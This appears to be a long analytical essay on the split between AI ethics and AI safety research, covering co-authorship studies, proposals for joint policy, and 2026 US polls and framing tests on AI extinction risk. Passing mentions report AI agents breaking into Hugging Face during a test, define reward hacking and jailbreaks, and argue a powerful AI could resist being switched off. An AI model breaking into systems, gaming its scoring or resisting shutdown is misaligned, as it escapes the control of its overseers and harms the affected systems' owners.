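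Yoshua Bengio had already taken the critique in this direction. In the Jacobin cover story that described the ideal worker, Bengio was also asked about Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who thinks people should accept AI as humanity's successor, and Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Bengio said they were playing dice with humanity's future, and that trying to build AI that has its own interests and could overpower us should be a crime.

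Hedges describes Altman and Musk in almost the same terms, but he fears the capitalists more than their technology. Internazionale's July essay *Bernie Sanders si sbaglia sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) had already complained that Sanders bases his policy on the companies' exaggerated claims about their products, when the real dangers are the more tangible effects on people's lives. Evidence about what billionaires believe can't settle this disagreement. A billionaire's dream of replacing humanity is dangerous only if his machine will work, so Sanders's argument also depends on the premise that it might. He offers the machines' command of language and mathematics as initial evidence.

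This disagreement matters less for the law than for the theory. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks and to give up on general AI, because nobody can test it for safety. Sanders wants Congress to ban the most powerful form of general AI. A progressive who thinks Sanders's fear of extinction is nonsense could still vote for his ban for the reason Gebru and Torres give.

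## Separate research fields and proposals to connect them

How often AI ethics and AI safety researchers write papers together gives some idea of how far apart the two fields are. Co-authors have to agree, at least roughly, on what the problem is and what counts as evidence, whereas people who disagree about the danger can more easily vote for the same ban.

### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology in general, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. They listed 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking" (when an AI exploits a loophole in how people score it), and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic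 bias". They kept every paper that matched at least one term, but in a trial on papers they had sorted by hand, 56 per cent of the unrelated ones matched an ethics term. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

Roytburg and Miller then assigned each paper to a field by its vocabulary. Of the papers, 44.6 per cent had only safety terms, 45.9 per cent had only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent had both. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

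Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field. In an invented example, five of a network's ten links join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join one of each. Eight of the ten links stay inside a field, so homophily is 80 per cent. Safety researchers take part in seven links, of which five (71 per cent) stay inside their field. Ethics researchers take part in five, of which three (60 per cent) stay inside theirs. Both figures are lower than the overall one because the links between fields count in each field's figure but only once in the total. If researchers in two fields of equal size chose their co-authors at random, about half of all links would stay inside a field.

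In the real network, homophily was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. About one link in six therefore crosses between the fields, compared with about one in two expected by chance. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, they almost never found a separation this wide.

But 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both lists. The three percentages are consistent only if the count had only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each of these mixed authors to the field that author leaned toward. They can't have left them out, because nobody who used only safety terms could have written a paper with somebody who used only ethics terms, so there would have been no links between the fields to count. Their statement that four in five collaborations join people *exclusively* focused on one field is therefore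 too strong.

Their claim that the connection between the fields is fragile needs a similar correction. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of these chains and the top 5 per cent on 88.1 per cent. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent. The whole network depends on a few very well-connected people, and the divide between the fields adds little to this dependence.

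The gap between the fields is also smaller than the word "schism" suggests. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. They connect 23.6 per cent of pairs within safety but only 15.0 per cent within ethics, so two random ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected this way than a random ethics researcher and a random safety researcher.

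Co-authorship doesn't measure whether researchers read, cite or learn from the other field, or explain why they don't write together. Distance could be one reason, since most people write with colleagues who work nearby, and sociologists seldom work near engineers. The conference data also leave out journals and preprints, where much safety research appears. The list of safety terms includes some as general as "human feedback" and "testing", so many people counted on that side may have no opinion about extinction. The 83.1 per cent is therefore better evidence of two kinds of research than of a dispute between them.

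Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the disagreement more directly by checking whether papers discuss the other field's ideas. They had a language model score the full texts of nearly all their 3,555 papers, and it put 95.4 per cent in a category they call disengagement. Only a quarter of ethics papers and two-fifths of safety papers mention the other field, usually in passing. Of the 163 papers that do more, 32 attack the other side's position, 72 present both fields' concerns without addressing their differences, and 59 try to connect them. Attacks were more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers, though rare in both.

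These small numbers are approximate. The researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and the researchers changed some of their scores after reading the model's reasons. "Disengagement," which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal, is also a harsh word for many of these papers. A paper on a better statistical test for fair lending, for example, has no particular reason to mention superintelligence.

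### What each side holds against the other

Luke Thorburn of King's College London and his co-authors collected the two sides' complaints in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a few months after the pause letter. They withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had helped them because the subject was so sensitive.

People in AI ethics complained of contempt from safety advocates, who had called their concerns dumb or less serious than extinction, and from companies that had fired people for raising those concerns and were now spending heavily on alignment. They also criticized the science, saying that safety researchers didn't explain how AI would kill everyone, relied on faulty comparisons with nuclear weapons, and presented guesses as certainties.

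People in AI safety complained that their critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and ridiculed it instead, calling language models "spicy autocorrect" and the fear of them a religion. They also thought the TESCREAL label unfair. Some said that anyone who raised the subject risked being treated as crazy at work.

Better manners would settle some of the disputes between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. For example, safety people went to ethics conferences and asked researchers point-blank why they dismissed the risk. The visitors probably saw this as ordinary conversation, but their hosts felt interrogated. Better manners won't settle the main disagreement, which Thorburn and his co-authors think is about how likely AI is to escape control. They trace many of the other disputes to it, including those over money, urgency and good faith. That seems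 right, since anyone who puts the chance near zero will find it hard to see why an honest and sensible person keeps bringing it up.

Some people in AI ethics asked the safety side to acknowledge, before any reconciliation, that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety researcher could agree that some companies benefit without weakening the argument for extinction risk.

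The two sides also want different people in charge, as Oldenburg and Papyshev found in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compared one manifesto from each of three camps. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute represented those who fear extinction, Gebru's institute represented critical scholars, and the investor Marc Andreessen represented people who want AI to develop faster. Yudkowsky's institute wants governments to build a global "off switch" for superintelligence. Gebru's wants the communities that technology has harmed to help design research, be paid for it, and be free to refuse a harmful system even if it works.

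Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their particular remedy. This is a weak criticism of the two camps that issue warnings, because warning that something will happen unless we stop it implies that we can stop it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also credit only Gebru's institute with refusing to build on principle, although an off switch is also a way of refusing. The two institutes disagree more about who should refuse, and a researcher who trusts neither governments nor experts to speak for poor communities won't be satisfied with a treaty between governments. One text per camp is too little evidence to generalise confidently about a field, which Oldenburg and Papyshev partly acknowledge by calling their analysis a snapshot.

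Oldenburg and Papyshev propose judging AI policy by its observed results. Governments would try rules out on a small scale, keep public records of the harm AI does, compensate the people harmed, and revise the rules as they learn. The safety side would have to adjust much more than the other side, because it would have to treat its worst scenarios as hypotheses and wait for evidence. They note that nuclear regulators learned from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but they admit that there might be no second chance after a loss of control over AI, and they leave open whether the comparison holds.

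### Whether the fields should merge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three ways of "bridging" the divide: connecting the communities, for instance through joint doctoral programmes; reconciling the moral and political worldviews behind them; and working on problems that both fields already have. They argue only for the third. They leave the other two to sociologists and anthropologists and doubt that either is always feasible or even desirable.

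They argue against merging the fields because separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry, which a forced synthesis might dilute. A single field could end up with one set of funders and reviewers, and questions that didn't interest them might go unstudied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh even see some value in confrontation, because it can expose whose evidence people treat as authoritative. They concede that bridging the fields could sometimes weaken AI regulation, presumably because a position acceptable to both sides may place few demands on companies.

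Separation also has drawbacks. Researchers can reinvent what people in the other field already know, and both groups may neglect a problem that lies between the fields. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations. People who distrust AI companies will probably want to know this before they accept an invitation to cooperate, though it doesn't affect the argument.

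### Shared problems

The least ambitious proposal is for the two fields to share methods. Ethics researchers have long studied transparency because people refused a loan by a bank's software need a reason they can challenge or act on. Safety researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal calculations, in order to monitor and control what it does. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability tools to audit for discrimination. If an auditor could see a hiring program inferring applicants' race from their postcodes, she wouldn't have to deduce it from thousands of rejections.

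The two goals are still different. A correct description of the model's calculations might be useless to the woman who wants a loan, and an explanation she can understand might describe them incorrectly. Ethics researchers would have to work on tools that may never help an individual complainant, and safety researchers would have to work on ordinary software that poses no threat to civilisation.

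Oversight and accountability overlap in a similar way. "Scalable oversight" is the safety field's term for ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the result. Each needs the other, since holding a supervisor responsible for decisions she can't follow is pointless, and a supervisor who answers to nobody may not check carefully. Roytburg and Miller would also use participatory design, in which people affected by a system help design it, to decide which human values the supervisors should enforce. Safety researchers would then have to stop treating the choice of whose values to enforce as a detail. Ethics researchers would have to turn some of their demands for justice into something engineers can measure, and would probably lose part of the meaning.

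The papers that connect the fields mostly concern values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 31 per cent of the 59 connecting papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25 per cent with teaching models human preferences, against roughly 10 per cent of disengaged papers in each case. None of the 59 dealt with making systems robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. Only six of the 163 engaged papers dealt with whether individually safe AI systems remain safe together. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, that looks like a serious gap for both fields.

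The two fields can conflict even when they share a problem. Some methods for removing toxic language from a model's output have biased the model against marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore want tests that a model can pass only if it both resists "jailbreaks", prompts that trick it into breaking its rules, and treats different groups fairly. But a joint test is little help when the fields' goals conflict. Safety researchers tend to worry that criminals will misuse freely available models, while ethics researchers also worry about a few companies controlling access to models they don't release. Making a model freely available reduces that control but makes misuse easier.

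### The same law for different reasons

In an incompletely theorised agreement, parties support the same measure for different reasons. A ban on superintelligence that both Sanders and Gebru's readers supported would be an example. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, took the idea from constitutional law and proposed it for AI policy more than a year before ChatGPT. It suits cases where the parties can't settle their theoretical dispute soon and face a practical problem that can't wait. Stix and Maas say that such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

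They suggest four areas of policy where the two fields could agree:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- limits on technology that lets the powerful shape what people see and believe

People can support limits on such technology for different reasons. Someone worried about the present wants to stop companies and governments from manipulating people, while someone worried about the distant future may fear that one generation will use AI to impose its values on all later ones. A law requiring transparency from whoever uses these tools would serve both purposes without having to mention either.

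Stix and Maas support their case with three historical examples. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which stimulated a well-informed public discussion. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnologists quarrelled in public in 2003 and, according to Stix and Maas, missed a chance to influence policy. These examples can't prove that unity brings success, especially since the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to limit missile defences. But they make it plausible that politicians find it easier to ignore experts who are fighting one another.

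Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreements have weaknesses. The parties may not discover the limits of their agreement until it breaks down. Suppose a bill requires companies to test their models for racial bias and loss of control, and the industry offers to support it if lawmakers drop the loss-of-control tests. Ethics groups might accept, and safety groups would lose the tests they wanted. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to name concrete measures, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

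Both sides would have to cooperate without first winning the argument, and let an ally campaign for the same law on grounds they think are wrong. This would be hard for Gebru, who might rather lose a vote than win it with warnings of extinction. Safety advocates would have to put political effort into measures that may matter little if superintelligence arrives soon. Stix and Maas don't ask the communities to merge, and they accept that some policies will interest only one community. We can only learn how many organisations will cooperate this way by looking at actual alliances.

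### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

The most ambitious proposal would change what existential risk means. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns differed from his because they weren't "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects such a sharp division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis. It holds that an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

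Kasirzadeh's argument comes from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance can spread from one part to the next and may grow, as when one failed power station overloads others. The system can absorb a lot of disturbance, but past a threshold it changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh applies this idea to the economy, politics and the military, which all depend on one another.

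She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. Surveillance has spread to democracies, where people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each development makes the others worse. For example, people who no longer believe official announcements may ignore a warning about an epidemic.

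If the accumulative hypothesis is right, work on disinformation or surveillance also reduces existential risk, and much of the distraction argument no longer applies. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar route from human rights violations to collapse. The accumulative hypothesis is also easier to study than the decisive one, because researchers can observe some of the early stages. They can already measure unemployment and trust in institutions, though it may be hard to tell how much of any change is due to AI.

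Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous. Climate scientists, however, can add up emissions in tonnes and estimate the resulting warming with well-tested physics. Nobody has a common unit for harms as different as a fabricated video and a lost job, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to find the critical thresholds. Her scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is. It also includes engineered germs and attacks on power grids, which could be catastrophic even without biased software. A society that collapses may still recover, so the hypothesis also needs a reason to think that this collapse would be permanent.

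To accept the accumulative hypothesis, safety researchers would have to stop assuming that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, and perhaps give up some of the money that now goes to preventing one. They could still worry about superintelligence, because both hypotheses could be true. Ethics researchers would have to stop treating existential risk as a fantasy of the rich. They might also dislike the resulting priorities among the harms they study. Kasirzadeh says that not every social harm has existential implications, so a funder who cared only about preventing collapse might pay for work on disinformation and ignore errors in face recognition, even though police who arrest a man because of a false match have wronged him whether or not his arrest makes collapse more likely.

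## How extinction risk is worded for left-leaning audiences, and what polls and tests show

Kasirzadeh uses a whole paper to explain how small harms might add up to a catastrophe, but a campaigner usually has only a sentence or two and must choose which part of the danger to mention. Researchers call the result a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects which causes, victims and remedies the audience sees. A frame's effect depends partly on what the audience already believes, and American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in 2026.

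### What Democrats already believe

By the autumn, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Around eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

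Answers about extinction vary much more, because pollsters ask different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument that asked whether extinction was likely. Politico's poll offered several levels of risk, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 vote. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). A poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked people to rate a list of dangers (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

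| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | Everyone | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction likely | 27% | not given | not given |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk | 63% | 72% | 61% |
| Politico, same poll | 2,064 adults | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% | 43% | 34% |
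| Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October | Registered voters | Could risk humankind's future | 62% | not given | not given |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9 to 13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk | 33% | 40% | 24% |

The difference between about a third and 63 per cent comes mostly from which answers the pollster counts. The higher figure, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, includes 26 points from people who chose "moderate", and nobody knows whether they were thinking of one chance in three or one in fifty. On the stricter measures, roughly a third of Americans and two-fifths of Democrats think the danger is high. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to think so.

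Democrats worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 68 per cent of them saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 66 per cent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Only 36 per cent of Republicans agreed about inequality, a gap of 30 points, compared with 16 on extinction. A campaign therefore has good reason to talk about inequality if it is aimed only at the left, and to avoid the subject if it needs Republican votes.

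Some of this worry may be about who is in office. In the same poll, 92 per cent of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and they might be less alarmed under a president they trusted. The polls also treat Democrats as a single group, so they don't show what union organisers or readers of Jacobin think.

Most voters who believe in the danger don't treat it as a top political issue. Only 6 per cent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, nearly all, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out. That means roughly 7 per cent of those who think extinction likely rank AI that high, hardly more than among voters in general. Perhaps they feel helpless, or perhaps it is easy to tell a pollster that something is "likely" without quite believing it. News doesn't seem to change the belief much. The 62 per cent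 in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is about the same as in August 2025, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in between.

Figures by race are harder to find. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and asked whether they felt optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future. Black respondents were more optimistic than pessimistic, by 47 per cent to 33, as were Hispanic respondents, by 46 to 36. White respondents without a degree were slightly pessimistic, by 43 to 41. Men were optimistic by 48 to 39 and women pessimistic by 43 to 40. Software like the programs Buolamwini and Gebru tested makes more mistakes about black people, but we can learn little from this survey about how respondents view such bias, because somebody can expect AI to improve medicine and also expect the police to misuse it.

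Few pollsters ask about bias. It isn't among the five dangers that The Pulse of NH lists from the ABC poll. A questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) mentions programs that treated people unfairly by race or gender, but it groups them with incorrect information and broken regulations, so the answers can't show how people view bias alone. In the closest result, from a survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. People may object because they expect discrimination or because they don't want a machine to judge them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms as a group were more likely than existential ones, but no recent poll seems to show whether Democrats worry more about bias than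 about extinction.

### The figures Sanders quotes

In his Senate speech of 2 December, Bernie Sanders said that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and that 81 per cent think Congress isn't doing enough to regulate AI, Yeni Şafak reports. The 70 per cent almost certainly comes from a March poll in which Gallup asked people whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Forty-eight per cent were strongly opposed and 23 per cent somewhat opposed.

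The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found only 49 per cent opposed in a survey that ended in March, and 61 per cent by July. The 22-point gap between the two March polls probably comes from the wording, the answer options or the sampling. Sanders's figure was at the top of the range in March, but the ABC poll had reached 72 per cent by October, so his figure was probably about right when he used it.

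The source of Sanders's 81 per cent is harder to trace. In March, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac University (2026) that "the government" was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey 68 per cent said it had done too little, and in the ABC poll two-thirds said so of the federal government. The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked about Congress, but only 54 per cent of voters said it wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) does report a figure of 81 per cent, but for the share of Democrats and independents who think large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Sanders may have been using a later poll. On the published figures, his number looks high for the whole country and about right for Democrats, 80 per cent of whom told ABC's pollsters that the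 government was doing too little.

His figure of 73 per cent for Americans who fear for humanity's survival is also higher than any in the table. Using the lower numbers would barely weaken his case, because majorities of both parties want more regulation.

### "Is that not existential for her?"

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave the best-known progressive answer to talk of extinction on 1 November 2023, shortly before the British summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which people call existential because they could endanger humanity. She then asked whether AI's harms are not also existential for a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a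 young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety has to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

In the speech, Harris uses "existential" first for threats to the species and then for anything that threatens to destroy the life a person has. She doesn't claim, as Kasirzadeh later did, that one kind of harm could lead to the other. The broader sense gives the father in prison the same standing as the victims of a pandemic, which is what many people in AI ethics had been asking for. It also leaves no special word to distinguish a disaster that nobody survives from a harm that can be partly remedied, as when a court releases the father.

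Harris's account of the larger danger also omits the possibility that AI could escape human control. In both her examples, a human enemy uses AI as a weapon, so a listener could agree with every sentence and still think that such an escape will never happen.

Garrison Lovely's "Can Humanity Survive AI?", the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue, keeps the argument that humans could lose control of AI and gives socialists their own reason to believe it. Socialists already think that companies pursue profit at the expense of everything else, and Lovely asks them to imagine a far more capable machine pursuing its goal in the same way. He answers the objection that someone could just unplug it by saying that it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so it might be harder to switch off than the New York Stock Exchange. He thinks the dispute between people who fear extinction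 and people who fear present harms obscures a more important one, between those who want AI to be profitable and those who want it to be humane.

One objection to blaming capitalism is that the Soviet Union had no capitalists and still built nuclear and biological weapons, with terrible accidents. Lovely replies that a company keeps the profit from automation while everyone shares the risk, whereas a government also has to consider stability and popular support. This makes it plausible that capitalism increases the danger, but not that public ownership would remove it, since a state laboratory could also lose control of the same AI.

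Lovely's later book, *Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It*, concentrates on replacement. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) introduces the book with a man who doesn't mind that Claude solves his team's technical problems in minutes, but does mind that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. "Replace" can mean what happened to him or what a superintelligence might do to the species. According to the publisher's description, Lovely argues that people let the project continue because they don't know about it, don't believe it will work or don't think they can stop it. A book that makes the danger feel familiar might help persuade those who don't believe it will work.

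Sanders more often focuses on who owns AI. In September he told a meeting in Washington that a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions about AI, and that the public had had virtually no say. His audience is already suspicious of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace workers. Most also thought the companies were pursuing medical and scientific advances. Distrust is common among Republicans as well. In a 2025 poll, only 8 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans trusted technology companies to give safety enough priority.

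Sanders has also compared AI to ordinary dangerous products. He told the Senate that there would be an uproar if a toy killed children, and that a health department would shut a restaurant that made its customers ill (Common Dreams). The progressive campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 76 per cent said yes and 12 per cent said no (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). But the question mentioned no downside, and the item before it mentioned biological weapons and blackmail, which may have made people more cautious. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September did include a trade-off. It asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, and 73 per cent chose safety (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

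### One claim in four frames

Take a short version of the claim about loss of control. It has three premises:

1. Companies may soon build a machine far more capable than people.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control such a machine.
3. If people lose control of it, they may never get it back.

Here are four invented leaflets, each of which presents this claim to a left-leaning reader.

- Competition: "Companies are racing to build machines that outdo us at everything. None of them can control such a machine, none can afford to stop, and once we lose control we won't get it back."
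- Oligarchy: "A few billionaires are building machines smarter than any of us. They admit they can't control them, and nobody elected them to take that risk."
- Product safety: "A toy company has to show that its toys are safe before it sells them. AI companies should have to do the same."
- Jobs: "AI companies are building machines that can do any job better than you can. Their owners won't need to pay you."

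| Premise | Competition | Oligarchy | Product safety | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far more capable than people | keeps | keeps | drops | keeps |
| 2. Nobody can control it | keeps | keeps | weakens to "nobody has shown it is safe" | drops |
| 3. The loss may be permanent | keeps | drops | drops | drops |
| Adds | No company can afford to stop | The wrong people are deciding | Tests before sale can find the danger | Owners will use the machines to replace workers |

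The jobs leaflet is the furthest from the original claim. Owners gain most from machines that obey them, so mass unemployment is more likely if premise 2 is false and the machines do obey. A reader could accept the whole leaflet without considering what happens if the machines stop obeying.

Readers can easily misunderstand the word "control" in the oligarchy leaflet. Many will take the complaint to be that billionaires control AI, which implies that humans haven't lost control of it. These readers might be satisfied if an elected government took over the machines.

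A practical weakness of the product-safety leaflet is that it implies the danger begins when a company sells something. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. Campaigners can also ask for checks on training and internal use, but the comparison with toys then becomes less natural, because few people worry about toys before they are sold.

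Only the competition leaflet keeps all three premises. It is probably also the hardest to sell to anyone who doesn't already distrust capitalism.

### A test with eighteen messages

The most relevant test comes from a group led by the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences likely to act on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw fifteen random sets of four messages and picked the most and least persuasive in each set.

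This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children came second, and those about existential risk came last. The three messages about children also had the most similar scores, so the theme seems to work whatever the wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, though much of mental health's poor score came from one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

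Because the test only ranks six themes against each other, it can show that messages about extinction move people less than the other five, but not that they fail to move people. It also measures what people say would persuade them, which may differ from what does. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt the first-place result for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

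The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but the full text reports that it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The discussion section mentions that Trump voters responded to messages about weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't describe how Harris voters ranked the themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations for why extinction tested poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives. These are reasonable explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinion despite being about mass death. They argue that viewers had seen pictures of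 Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. If so, AI extinction may have tested poorly mainly because people have few pictures to associate with it. The break-ins of 2026, which happened nine months after the test, might supply some.

The theme that works best nationally may not work best on the left. In a separate survey, Seismic asked about 10,000 people in five countries to choose between opposed statements in fifteen questions, then sorted them statistically into twenty groups. One group, the "World Guardians", is socially progressive, fairly affluent and slightly older than average. Its members don't feel that their own jobs are especially exposed to AI, but they worry about AI making decisions in war (57 per cent) and politics (54 per cent), and about climate change. Seismic singled out this group partly because it was concerned and politically active, so its concern is to be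 expected. Its members' views on their own jobs still suggest that a message about losing one's job could miss a large part of the progressive audience.

Seismic's six themes didn't include the environment. About two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans are now extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on it. The Democratic share was about half in 2025. In an earlier survey of Americans who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement, more than a third said that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up often. The environment might therefore work better on the left than any of the themes Seismic tested, but it has even less to do with loss of control than jobs do.

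Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns Democrats and Republicans different frames and compares the results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and tested whether their views held when questions were reworded. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 per cent of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The survey measured support for these policies but didn't compare reasons for supporting them.

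### From worry to a ban

Campaigners who want to prevent extinction need policy as well as worried voters. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this policy will come through what they call spillover, in which governments adopt safeguards against immediate harms and later use them against larger dangers. For example, public demand for action on chatbots that encourage suicide could lead lawmakers to introduce compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Environmental policy grew in a similar way, from separate worries about air, wildlife and energy.

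The researchers admit that this may not happen. Lawmakers could respond to the suicides by setting age limits for chatbots and do nothing more. The jobs frame has the same weakness, because retraining schemes and unemployment benefits would address the worry about jobs without delaying superintelligence.

Polls offer weak support for spillover. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that worry about jobs is especially common among those who want the government to restrict AI. But a poll can't show whether the worry about jobs came first. Some people may dislike AI in general and agree with every complaint about it.

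Fewer people want to pause or stop AI than see it as a danger. In Politico's poll, 72 per cent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and 58 per cent wanted to pause AI development. Among Trump voters the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Most of the adults CBS surveyed worried that AI might act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the country had to compete with China. A permanent ban on superintelligence would still let companies develop other AI, so it may be more popular than stopping AI altogether, but campaigners will have to explain the difference.

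Any international ban would also need countries to cooperate, and the left is easier to persuade on that point. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that six in ten Democrats want the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans want it to act independently. Greater dislike of AI does not always come with greater demand for rules. In the same poll, only 69 per cent of voters under 30 thought regulation urgent, compared with 84 per cent of those aged 65 or over, although under-30s were the most likely to say in ABC's poll that AI was bad for society.

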